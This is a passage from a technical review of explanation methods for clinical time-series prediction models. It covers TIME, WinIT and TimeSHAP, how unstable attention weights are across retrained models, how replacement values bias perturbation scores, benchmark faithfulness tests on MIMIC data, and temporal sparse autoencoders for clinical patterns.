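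FIT and WinIT both need a prediction at every time step. The kidney models make only one prediction, after t7, so a user would have to either run them on shorter records than they were trained on or use only the effects on the final prediction.

### TIME

*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) introduces TIME, a method for describing a model's behaviour over a whole cohort before deployment. TIME removes a patient's values by replacing them with another patient's. For example, it can give every kidney patient the eGFR values of a randomly chosen other patient for t5 to t7 and leave the rest of the record unchanged. If the model's errors increase, the model was relying on eGFR in that period.

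For feature $j$ in the window from $k_1$ to $k_2$, the importance is the average increase in error over $M$ patients and a set $P$ of random reshuffles:

$$I_j[k_1,k_2]=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\pi\in P}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[L\left(y_i,f(X_i^{\pi})\right)-L\left(y_i,f(X_i)\right)\right]$$

$L$ is the error on a patient whose true outcome is $y_i$, and $X_i^{\pi}$ is that patient's record after the swap. Because the formula uses errors, TIME can only be applied to patients whose outcomes are already known. Unlike TimeSHAP and WinIT, it measures a feature's effect on accuracy rather than on the predictions themselves. A feature that changes predictions without making them more accurate can therefore have large TimeSHAP scores and no importance in TIME.

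The method then goes through three steps for each feature:

1. Swap the feature's whole series to see whether the feature matters at all.
2. Find the most important window by trimming the start and end of the series. A binary search looks for the longest stretches whose importance stays below a small share of the total. In Sood and Craven's hospital experiment, that share was 5% for each end.
3. Shuffle each patient's own values within the window. If eGFR readings of 60, 50 and 40 become 40, 60 and 50, their average stays the same but the decline disappears. A growing error then indicates that the model uses the order of the readings.

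TIME tests each step for significance. It calculates the p-value by counting the reshuffles in which the error is no larger than with the original data, adding one, and dividing by the number of reshuffles plus one. With 200 reshuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. TIME tests a feature's window and order only if the feature itself passes, and corrects for the number of tests so that on average no more than about 10% of its findings should be false. A significant result means that this model's accuracy depends on the feature in these patients, but it doesn't show whether the feature affects the disease.

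In simulations with 10 features, five of them relevant, TIME found 93% of the relevant features, and about 4% of the features it reported were irrelevant. The best competing method, which shuffles each time step separately instead of whole windows, found 84%, and 16% of the features it reported were irrelevant. Sood and Craven wanted to include TimeSHAP and FIT in the comparison, but TimeSHAP had no public code at the time and FIT was too slow.

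They then analysed an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from 76 features over 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. Using TIME, they identified 31 features as important, nearly always in the later hours, and found that order mattered for some of them. A new LSTM trained only on those features and windows reached an AUC of 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original and 0.801 for one trained on 31 features and windows chosen at random. The random selection did fairly well because much of the information in these records is redundant, so the test can't show very precisely which parts the original model used.

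TIME reports a single continuous window per feature, which covers the same time steps for every patient. This suits a model that always relies on the last 12 hours. But if a fall in blood pressure matters whenever it happens, such as at hour 6 for one patient and hour 40 for another, the window will probably cover most of the stay.

### What the scores can say about a pathway

The three methods differ in scope and in what they remove:

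| | TimeSHAP | WinIT | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | One prediction for one patient | One patient's predictions over a following window | A model's errors over a cohort |
| Removes | Combinations of events, features or groups of cells | One feature from a given time up to the prediction | One feature during a window |
| Replacement | Average values | Values generated from the patient's past | Another patient's values |
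| Score shows | Whether risk rose or fell, and by how much | Size of the change only | How much accuracy suffers |

TimeSHAP, WinIT and TIME don't by themselves identify the later feature through which an earlier feature influenced the prediction. For example, two simple models might predict a kidney patient's risk. One adds 0.2 to the risk only if eGFR is low at t6 and haemoglobin is low at t7. The other adds 0.1 for each low reading independently. For a patient with both low readings, Shapley values assign 0.1 to each reading in both models, so the scores can't show whether the readings act together or separately.

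The paired test for edges in the kidney models would distinguish the two models. It changes eGFR once with haemoglobin at its recorded value and once with haemoglobin at a reference value. TimeSHAP already computes predictions for many such combinations, but averages them into one score per item.

WinIT also leaves the other features as recorded. If a drop in blood pressure led staff to give a vasopressor, removing the drop leaves the vasopressor in the record, so the score for blood pressure omits any part of the drop's effect that reached the prediction through the drug. A long delay between an observation and its effect may suggest that something happened in between, but a model can also respond late, as the lactate example shows.

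### Impossible patients

Removing the drop but keeping the vasopressor also creates a record in which a patient received a strong drug for no apparent reason. The model may never have seen such a record in training, so its prediction may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real patients.

TimeSHAP has a similar problem because it replaces removed values with averages. About 11% of the kidney patients have a stage 5 entry at t6, so removing that entry would replace a yes or no with 0.11. Replacing only eGFR would leave some patients with stage 5 disease and an average eGFR. In intensive-care data, the columns that mark which values staff measured must also change, or the model will treat an average potassium level as a real test result.

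TIME uses real values, but they may not fit the rest of the patient's record. Sood and Craven warn that such combinations can inflate the importance of correlated features, and suggest swapping those features together. For kidney patients, that could mean swapping eGFR and disease stage together. WinIT's generator produces values that follow from the patient's past, but it does not use the other features' values from the removed period. It could therefore generate a normal blood pressure while the patient is clearly collapsing.

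Kim, Mun and colleagues (*Delta-XAI*, 2025) measured how unrealistic records become when removed observations are replaced in different ways, using a generative model's error on the altered records. On MIMIC-III, the error was 0.840 with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with the last earlier value. Replacing the same observations with zeros also appeared to move the predictions more than twice as much as repeating the last value did. Part of that difference is probably due to the zeros making the records unrealistic.

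However, a more realistic replacement can remove less information. A kidney patient's age is the same at all eight visits, so replacing the age at t6 with the age at t5 changes nothing, and age will seem irrelevant even if the model relies on it heavily. The same applies to a stage 5 entry that persists from t5 to t7. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* compares deleting events, replacing them with the median, and replacing them with the patient's nearest observed value. It prefers the nearest value as the most realistic, but this replacement also removes little when a measurement barely changes.

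The choice of replacement does not always matter much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between zeros and averages on most of its datasets, and averages did better in the few cases where the difference was substantial. Random samples from the training data improved the results slightly but took far more computation. *DynSHAP* (2026) points out that sampled values can also produce unrealistic records, and describes conditional versions of SHAP as a response. A hospital could first repeat an explanation with two reasonable replacements. If the main features differ between the two, the explanation depends too much on the replacement to guide a decision.

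### Later tests

WinIT has scored very differently in newer comparisons. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) criticised earlier tests for removing all the top observations at once, because those that raise the risk can cancel those that lower it. They removed observations one at a time and added up the size of every change in the prediction. For a model that predicts death from MIMIC-III data, the total after 50 removals was 0.342 for Integrated Gradients, 0.020 for WinIT and 0.015 for FIT.

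Kim and colleagues used the same kind of total but found that WinIT scored higher than Integrated Gradients, 19.64 to 13.42, with FIT at 3.40. Their own new method scored highest, at 23.87. They multiply these figures by 1,000, so they cannot be compared with the totals in *TIMING*.

Jang and colleagues explained single predictions of death and replaced observations with zeros. Kim and colleagues explained changes between consecutive predictions of deterioration and replaced observations by repeating the last value. Integrated Gradients usually measures change from a baseline of zero, while WinIT fills gaps with values that continue the patient's past, so each method did better in the test whose replacement values resembled its own. This may partly explain why the two methods' ranking reversed, but only an experiment that changed nothing except the replacement values could confirm it. FIT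 did poorly in both studies.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) adds that FIT's scores jump abruptly while patients' measurements change smoothly. The jumps make the scores hard to read at the bedside, but the scores may still be faithful to the model, since its predictions can jump too.

Recent methods still remove observations but change what they explain. *DeltaSHAP* uses Shapley values to explain why a patient's risk has just risen or fallen, which suits a ward where staff monitor a changing risk score. *TempShap* (2026) scores each input by how far back it lies and how far ahead the forecast reaches, so delayed effects appear separately in the results. It explains a forecast's error after the fact, so it can't help with a live alert. Its rankings also depend on how the test deletes data, which the paper describes as an open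 problem.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* recommends against black-box explanation methods for deep clinical models. In its tests on MIMIC-IV, Kernel SHAP, which TimeSHAP builds on, took much longer than Integrated Gradients and had little advantage over it. The study did not test TimeSHAP, WinIT or TIME. Its advice makes sense for a hospital that can access its model's gradients, but a hospital that bought a closed product cannot, and will have to rely on some method that removes observations.

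## Three tests of reliability: retrained models, a hospital benchmark and simulated life histories

A neural network starts training from random numbers, so a hospital that trains the same design twice on the same data gets two different models. They often predict about equally well, but their explanations for the same patient may differ. To test this, Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention from different random starts to predict death and sort patients into severity groups. For individual patients, attention scores differed significantly between versions, and high scores did not consistently fall on the same feature-time pairs. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is an unreliable explanation for clinical decisions based on many measurements over time.

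The version a hospital installs might put most of its attention on a fall in blood pressure at hour 12, while a version trained from another random start might predict the same risk for the same patient but put most of its attention on the breathing rate at hour 30. A doctor who rechecks the blood pressure because of the first explanation would then be responding partly to the choice of random start.

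Both kidney models compute an edge by multiplying several attention weights, so the edge can vary more than the weights themselves. If retraining raises the attention entry and both visit weights by half, the edge becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times as strong. Li and Padman already trained five versions of Chain-of-Influence for their accuracy figures, so comparing one patient's graph across the five would take little extra work.

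### An older dispute about attention

The argument over attention weights goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Jain and Wallace tested models that read text. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, their main findings were that researchers can alter a model's attention without changing its predictions and that entirely different sets of weights can perform equally well. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) confirmed the problem on two sets of medical records and five prediction tasks. Attention made the LSTMs substantially more accurate, but the weights did not justify the explanations people drew from them.

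The thousand LSTMs got different weights from ordinary training, which weakens one defence of using weights as an explanation. The defence is that a second set of weights only shows that the explanation isn't unique, because the original weights still took part in the calculation and nobody would have found the alternative without looking for it.

The anaesthesiology review still finds some value in attention. One model of anaesthetic depth gave slow brain waves more weight when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, as neurophysiologists would expect. That makes the weights plausible, but it doesn't show that another training run would produce them or that the prediction depended on them.

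### Where the variation comes from

Explanations other than attention also change with retraining. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. They trained pools of 100 networks on non-clinical data, including spoken letters and handwritten digits. They varied only one source of randomness per pool, either the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

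Apicella and colleagues then explained the predictions with four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. They compared two networks' explanations only when both put a case in the same class. Even then, the networks could rely on different features. On the tabular datasets, different starting weights generally led to the least agreement about which features ranked highest. A pool with more near-best models did not necessarily have more disagreement, so a developer has to compare the explanations directly.

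SHAP adds another source of variation because most versions estimate their scores by random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a refused loan. One run of SHAP attributes the refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run, with the same model and applicant, attributes it to savings, the checking account and credit history.

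Hwang and colleagues separate the two sources by changing one random seed at a time. They first retrain the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then keep the model fixed and redraw the 100 background cases that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. They compare the top three features from each run using the Jaccard distance, the share of listed features that do not appear in both lists. If one run lists eGFR, stage 5 and claims, and another lists eGFR, haemoglobin and phosphorus, the runs share one feature out of five and the distance is 0.8. The ordinary distance between the two sets of scores can be small even when the lists differ this much, because a slight change can reorder features with similar scores.

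Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets (392 and 988 cases), and SHAP's sampling caused more on the larger ones (about 45,000). High-confidence predictions were also affected. The kidney data is closer in size to the smaller datasets, so retraining would probably be the larger problem there. This is only a rough guide, since Hwang and colleagues studied ordinary tables rather than sequences.

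More repeatable scores are not always better. Summarising the background cases as a few typical ones reduced the variation between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data.

### What averaging hides and what it repairs

Averaging over patients can make an unstable explanation look stable. Suppose two versions of a model give these attention weights to the same blood-pressure reading in two patients:

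| | Version A | Version B | Mean over versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Patient 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean over patients | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Retraining cuts one patient's weight to a third and triples the other's, but the cohort mean stays at 0.4. Similarly, in the kidney studies, TFCAM, RETAIN and Chain-of-Influence all give high average weights to the last two visits, but they may still disagree about individual patients.

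Averaging scores over independently trained versions of a model can reduce the effect of random variation between them. If each version's score is a shared value plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 versions has a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √25 = 0.04. But if half the versions give 0.6 and the other half 0.2, the mean of 0.4 matches none of them, so a user also needs to see the spread. Wickstrøm, Mikalsen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Ensembles for Reliable and Explainable Predictions of Clinical Time Series*, used groups of models to attach an uncertainty to each explanation.

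An average over versions does not explain the one version that raised an alarm. A hospital that wants to use averaged explanations should also use the averaged prediction. With Integrated Gradients the two then match exactly, as long as every version uses the same baseline. If $\bar F$ is the average of $M$ models, then

$$\text{IG}_i(\bar F)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{IG}_i(F_m)$$

because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Shapley values have the same property. Attention weights do not, since the averaged prediction has no attention grid of its own. Edges in the kidney models have the same covariance problem when averaged over versions as when averaged over patients.

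### Explanations that change every five minutes

Instability can also appear within a single model as it updates its prediction with new data. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian examine a model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient will develop circulatory failure within 12 hours. They define circulatory failure as high lactate combined with either low blood pressure or a drug that supports the circulation. A seven-day record has 2,016 time steps and 231 features, or 465,696 cells. Each prediction has a separate score for every cell, so one such record produces about 939 million scores.

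They applied 14 explanation methods to two patients and found several problems:

- With gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, almost all the credit went to the current time step. The rest of the map was nearly empty, so it gave no view of the build-up to failure.
- Maps from gradient, occlusion and permutation methods changed considerably between two predictions made five minutes apart.
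- Removing or shuffling one cell at a time produced maps that looked like random noise.
- Some maps from occlusion and permutation methods gave scores to readings taken after the prediction.
- RETAIN's scores varied little and became large only after failure had begun.

There was also no obvious way to merge the maps from successive predictions into one account of how the patient deteriorated.

The scores for later readings are clearly wrong. Because the model has a causal mask, changing a reading at 10:05 should not affect the prediction at 10:00, so its correct score is zero. A nonzero score points to a fault in how the software calculated or combined the scores, or in the mask itself.

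The other problems are less clear-cut. As with FIT, abrupt changes in the maps may reflect real jumps in the prediction. The nearly empty maps could also be accurate if the model can predict from current blood pressure and lactate alone. The compared maps come from times when both patients were already in failure. The benchmark requires predictions only while the patient is not yet in failure, so the model may never have learned to predict sensibly once a patient is in failure.

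Yadav and Subbian recommend methods that learn a mask over the record. These methods search for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction, and they penalise masks that change abruptly between time steps. DynaMask replaces the masked values with local averages or similar smoothed values, while ExtremalMask learns replacements from the whole series. On the two patients, both methods produced smoother maps, with scores that rose before or near the onset of failure.

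The penalty encourages smoothness, so the smoothness is not independent evidence. The penalty could also cause a mask to spread credit from one decisive reading to its neighbours. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps by eye, so a useful next step would be to remove the highlighted cells and check whether the prediction changes more than it does when the cells highlighted by the other methods are removed. They present the maps as a tool for developers, not for bedside decisions.

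Their follow-up, *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025), estimates the uncertainty of each cell's score by using dropout to produce many slightly different masks and measuring how much the score varies across them. They suggest prioritizing cells with high scores and low uncertainty. For example, lactate with a score of 0.40 and a spread of 0.05 might deserve attention before heart rate with a score of 0.50 and a spread of 0.30.

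This would help a user spot scores that one sampling run happened to inflate. But training also pushes the masks towards low entropy and controlled variance, so a narrow spread may partly reflect the training objective. Dropout also may not reproduce the differences between models trained from separate random starts. The 1,000 LSTMs allow a direct check, because cells with low uncertainty in one version should receive similar scores in the others.

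### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Stable scores can still be unfaithful. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* tests faithfulness with two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the features that an explanation ranks as relevant. Sufficiency is the drop after removing the others, which leaves only the relevant ones:

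$$\text{comp}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{without relevant}}),\qquad \text{suff}=f(x)-f(x_{\text{only relevant}})$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low value means that the chosen features are sufficient. Li and Padman's deletion tests resemble the comprehensiveness measure.

Two invented models show why a benchmark needs both measures. Each predicts a risk of 0.8 or 0.1 from lactate and blood pressure, and the patient has abnormal values for both. The "either" model predicts 0.8 if at least one value is abnormal, and the "both" model only if both are. The last column is the benchmark's combined score, comp × (1 − suff).

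| Model | Features highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Lactate only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | Lactate and blood pressure | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Both | Lactate only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Both | Lactate and blood pressure | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the "either" model, lactate alone keeps the risk at 0.8, so an explanation that omits blood pressure still has perfect sufficiency. In the "both" model, removing lactate alone lowers the risk to 0.1, so the same explanation has the highest possible comprehensiveness. Only the explanation that includes both features does well on both measures.

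The combined score still cannot distinguish the two models, because the complete explanation scores 0.70 for each. The score also depends on what replaces the removed values.

### Six methods on three hospital tasks

The benchmark uses MIMIC-IV data to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task, the researchers trained three models: a transformer, StageNet, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. That makes nine pairings of model and task, six of which use attention.

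They compared six explanation methods with one another and with random scores. Besides Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, these included:

- LIME, which alters a patient's record many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer.
- GIM, a gradient method adapted to attention in language models.
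- Gradient-weighted attention, which the benchmark calls Chefer after its lead developer and which applies only to the six pairings with attention.

| Method | Pairings in which it beat random scores | Pairings in which it beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
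| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random scores in three of nine pairings, which is a poor result for methods that people use to justify clinical predictions. All three of DeepLIFT's failures involved attention-based models. LIME may have done poorly because it used only 200 altered copies of each record.

The lead of gradient-weighted attention over Integrated Gradients is less secure. If each of the six pairings were a coin toss, gradient-weighted attention would win at least four about a third of the time. The table also omits the size of each win, but the researchers report that Integrated Gradients was usually close behind when it did not come first. They suspect that the transformer for length of stay, where gradient-weighted attention did less well, was poorly trained. Its accuracy was 24%, compared with about 59% for the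 other two models.

Another reason ketoacidosis is a weak test is that perhaps only three of the samples the researchers explained had the condition. They explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task, and the transformer's published accuracy and F1 score imply that at most about 3 samples in 1,000 were positive.

The evaluation used a sample of the data to save computing time. Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which implies more than 40 hours, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which implies roughly three hours.

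These totals matter for auditing a whole cohort. SHAP's 300 hours come to about eight seconds per patient, so a clinician could probably wait for it to explain a single alert. The stronger argument against using SHAP at the bedside is that it was less faithful than Integrated Gradients in seven of the nine pairings.

### Why gradients change the picture

Raw attention leaves out what the model does with the information at each visit. In the simple attention from Shickel and Rashidi, the prediction depends on $c=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$. If the final score is $y=v\cdot c$, where $v$ holds the output weights, then the effect of slightly changing one attention weight is $v\cdot h_t$. Multiplying this by the weight itself gives

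$$\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_t}=\alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t)$$

which is exactly what position $t$ adds to the score.

Suppose t6 has an attention weight of 0.7 and t7 has 0.3, but $v\cdot h_t$ is 0.1 at t6 and 2.0 at t7. Raw attention ranks t6 first, but the contributions are the products, 0.07 and 0.60, so t7 matters far more. In a transformer, the method makes a similar calculation for the attention maps and then aggregates them. The result no longer divides the score exactly, but it still reflects whether attention to a position affects this prediction.

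The same calculation could improve the kidney models' attention matrix, although the edges would still not be specific to pairs of features.

The results from the thousand LSTMs and the benchmark conflict less than they appear to, because Yadav and Subbian found raw attention unreliable, while the benchmark supports attention combined with gradients. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* also tested raw attention on MIMIC-IV and found it much less faithful than Integrated Gradients.

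Gradients may also remove some of the disagreement between retrained versions. One version might give a visit an attention weight of 0.7 and multiply it by a value of 0.1, while another uses a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.7. The raw weights differ sevenfold, but the visit contributes 0.07 in both.

Other disagreements would remain, because the two studies measure different properties. Creatinine and eGFR carry much the same information, since laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine. One version of a model might rely on creatinine and another on eGFR, and both might make the same predictions. A faithful method would then correctly give a different explanation for each version. A method that always ranked the latest visit first would be perfectly stable across versions, whatever each model used.

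Applying Integrated Gradients and the removal tests to the thousand LSTMs could separate these cases. If Integrated Gradients agreed across versions where raw attention did not, the versions would probably be using the same readings through different internal weights, which would be a reason to use a better explanation method. If Integrated Gradients also disagreed, and each explanation passed the removal tests on its own version, the versions would be relying on different parts of the record. That would be a reason to average several models or find out why they differ.

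### When the order of events is the answer

Nobody knows the full rule behind a hospital death, so retraining and removal can't compare an explanation with a known rule. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) made up the rules themselves and simulated 100,000 children from birth to their sixteenth birthday, using patterns from DANLIFE, a large cohort study. Each record had three fixed characteristics (the mother's age, parental diabetes and parental ethnicity) and yearly counts of three kinds of adverse event, labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic.

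Twelve rules then determined who became ill. Some were based on the age at which events happened, some on their repetition or how close together they were, and three on their order. Under the simplest order rule, a child became ill if the first Dynamic event came before the first Loss event. About 5.7% of the children met this condition.

To make the task more realistic, Coupland and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the ill children in the training data as healthy, and the same number of healthy children as ill. They left the test data clean, so a model that had learned the rule could score perfectly. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve for the simplest order rule:

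| Model | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44.9% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 98.2% |
| MLSTM-FCN (recurrent and convolutional) | 99.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.8% |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 99.95% |
| InceptionTime (convolutional) | 99.99% |

Logistic regression reached an ordinary AUC of 95.7% on the same task, so a high AUC did not mean that a model had learned the order.

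Coupland and colleagues computed SHAP values for every model and pooled them in beeswarm plots, in which each dot is one person's score. The plot by feature combined each feature's scores over all ages. For most models, this plot correctly ranked Dynamic and Loss first. The pattern was clearest for XGBoost, followed by ResNet and MLSTM-FCN, and was very faint for InceptionTime, even though that model predicted best. In the LSTM with attention, parental diabetes appeared to lower the risk, although the rule did not include it.

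The plot by age combined the scores of all features at each age and had no clear trend. Neither plot revealed that the order of events mattered. Two invented children show why:

| | Dynamic event | Loss event | Becomes ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | Age 4 | Age 9 | Yes |
| Child B | Age 9 | Age 4 | No |

Each child has one Dynamic event and one Loss event, one at age 4 and the other at age 9. The children may get different SHAP scores, so the dots spread out, but neither plot has an axis that explains the spread. A reader needs to know which event happened at which age, but the plot by feature omits the ages and the plot by age omits the event types, so adding more children would not help.

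The patient-level plots kept both halves and fit the rule better, although the evidence comes from just two children. For the child who became ill, the Dynamic and Loss events had large positive scores. For the child who did not, the Loss event raised the predicted risk, and the absence of an earlier Dynamic event lowered it.

The pooled plots worked for a simpler rule in which Loss events mattered more at younger ages. The feature plot singled out Loss, and the age plot showed that its influence declined with age. A reader could combine the two plots because each event simply added to the risk.

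Patient-level scores failed on a harder order rule, in which SES events cancelled the effect of a Dynamic event before a Loss event. InceptionTime's area under the precision-recall curve was again above 99.9%, yet all the Dynamic events in the example had negative scores, as if they protected the child. XGBoost gave them both positive and negative scores. None of the models' explanations identified the role of the Dynamic events. The models had clearly learned to predict the outcome, so the explanations are probably mostly at fault. This failure is more worrying than RETAIN's on the simulated spikes, where the model itself might have missed the pattern.

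Coupland and colleagues suggest SHAPIQ, which scores combinations of inputs as well as single ones. They did not test it, but the two invented children show how it could help. A pair's score is the prediction with both events present, minus the two predictions with only one present, plus the prediction with neither. If the model outputs 1 for illness and 0 otherwise, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for child A and 0 for child B. Pooling these scores separately for "Dynamic first" and "Loss first" pairs would reveal the rule across the cohort. Three kinds of event over 16 years make 48 cells and 1,128 pairs, a manageable number.

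The same data would be a good test of the kidney models' graphs, which also connect pairs of cells. After training on the simplest order rule, a graph should have strong edges from earlier Dynamic events to later Loss events, and much weaker edges from earlier Loss events to later Dynamic events. The influence formula might not produce this difference, because its scores have no direction apart from the attention entry. Child B's edge from Loss to Dynamic could therefore be as strong as child A's edge from Dynamic to Loss.

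## A shared dictionary of clinical patterns with a selection for each patient

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, by Yeo, Kang and colleagues, introduces TI-SAE, a method that learns one dictionary of clinical patterns for all patients. Each pattern combines a few variables with the hours in which they are active, whereas the pooled plots of the simulated life histories separated the kinds of event from the ages at which they happened. A second component then selects the patterns that drive one patient's prediction, so the cohort and patient accounts use the same patterns.

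### Sparse autoencoders

Individual numbers in a network's hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that respond in several unrelated contexts. One suspected cause is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many of them.

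A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a longer list of activities $z$, one for each pattern in the dictionary. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the active patterns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write this as

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

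$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{reg}(z)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activities to zero and keeps the rest positive. Training minimises $\mathcal L$, the reconstruction error plus, in many versions, a penalty on activity. Other versions keep only the $K$ largest activities.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three patterns, each with a direction: kidney decline (1, 0), shock (0, 1) and severe infection (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) can be written as 3 units of kidney decline plus 4 of shock, or as 5 units of severe infection. A penalty on total activity selects infection because 5 is less than 7. The reader then sees one pattern instead of two, but that choice comes from the penalty, not from evidence about how the model works.

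The method became popular with language models. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. But retraining changes the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two dictionaries for the same language model shared only 30% of their features in the largest case. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the hidden state, not as a list of the features the model uses. This instability may matter less than the 30% figure suggests, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that recur across runs account for most of a dictionary's performance.

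Ordinary sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on patient records. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) found a sensible feature that combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white-cell count. But only 21% of features recurred across training runs. The dictionary also lost information. Its features predicted death from the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the full hidden states and 0.864 for simple counts of recorded events.

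Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard sparse autoencoders often find noisy or very local features because they ignore how meaning develops over a sequence. A dictionary of single readings would describe an episode of kidney failure poorly, because the episode lasts for hours and shows up in several blood tests.

### Patterns with variables and time windows

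Yeo and colleagues start with a finished prediction model and leave it unchanged. They arrange its hidden states in a grid with one cell per hour and variable, 48 by 135 for MIMIC-III. The dictionary has 1,280 patterns, and the activity of pattern $k$ at hour $t$ is

$$a_k(t)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{v\ \text{measured}} w_{k,v}\,(d_k\cdot h_{t,v})+b_k\Big)$$

Here $h_{t,v}$ is the hidden state for variable $v$ at that hour, and $d_k$ is the direction that activates the pattern. The weights $w_{k,v}$ are zero for all but five variables, and the decoder uses only the top three. Training also encourages each pattern to use variables from a single organ system. One kidney pattern, for example, consists of blood urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output.

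A small network then places four time windows, or "islands", on the activity curve. Each window is a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$:

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In one example, a window is centred at hour 24.2 with a width of 3.1 hours. Its strength is almost 1 at hour 24 and 0.14 at hour 18. Within the window, creatinine rises from 1.82 at hour 20 to 2.61 at hour 28.

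A pattern has the same variables for every patient, but the network computes the pattern's windows from each patient's activity curve. A kidney pattern can therefore be active around hour 10 in one patient and hour 40 in another, a difference that TIME's fixed windows cannot represent.

The 1,280 patterns have 5,120 windows in total. For each patient, the method keeps 128 of them and rebuilds the grid from those. Yeo and colleagues train the dictionary only to rebuild the hidden states, so it describes what the model represents, whether or not that affects the prediction.

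A separate selector handles the prediction by scoring each candidate window from its position, width, activity and variables, together with a summary of the patient, and turning the scores into weights that add up to 64. It is trained to select windows that reproduce the original model's prediction on their own and whose removal weakens that prediction.

The dictionary for predicting death in MIMIC-III gives a first account of the cohort through the 479 patterns that are active in more than 1% of episodes. When a pattern of high lactate with blood-pressure drugs is active, the odds of death are 6.6 times as high as when it is not. For a pattern of stable acid-base balance, they are about a seventh as high. Yeo and colleagues found that 385 of the 479 patterns were significantly associated with death, whereas chance alone would produce about 24 such associations at the usual 5% level.

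These odds describe the patients, not the model's use of the pattern. A pattern could be common among dying patients and still receive little weight from the selector. To find which patterns drive predictions across a cohort, a hospital would have to count or average the selections, which again requires a pooling rule.

Some patterns also include features that their names don't suggest. One for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetes is common among patients with acidosis. Another, for stable blood pressure, gives weight to a heart-failure marker that staff had not measured in any of the example patients.

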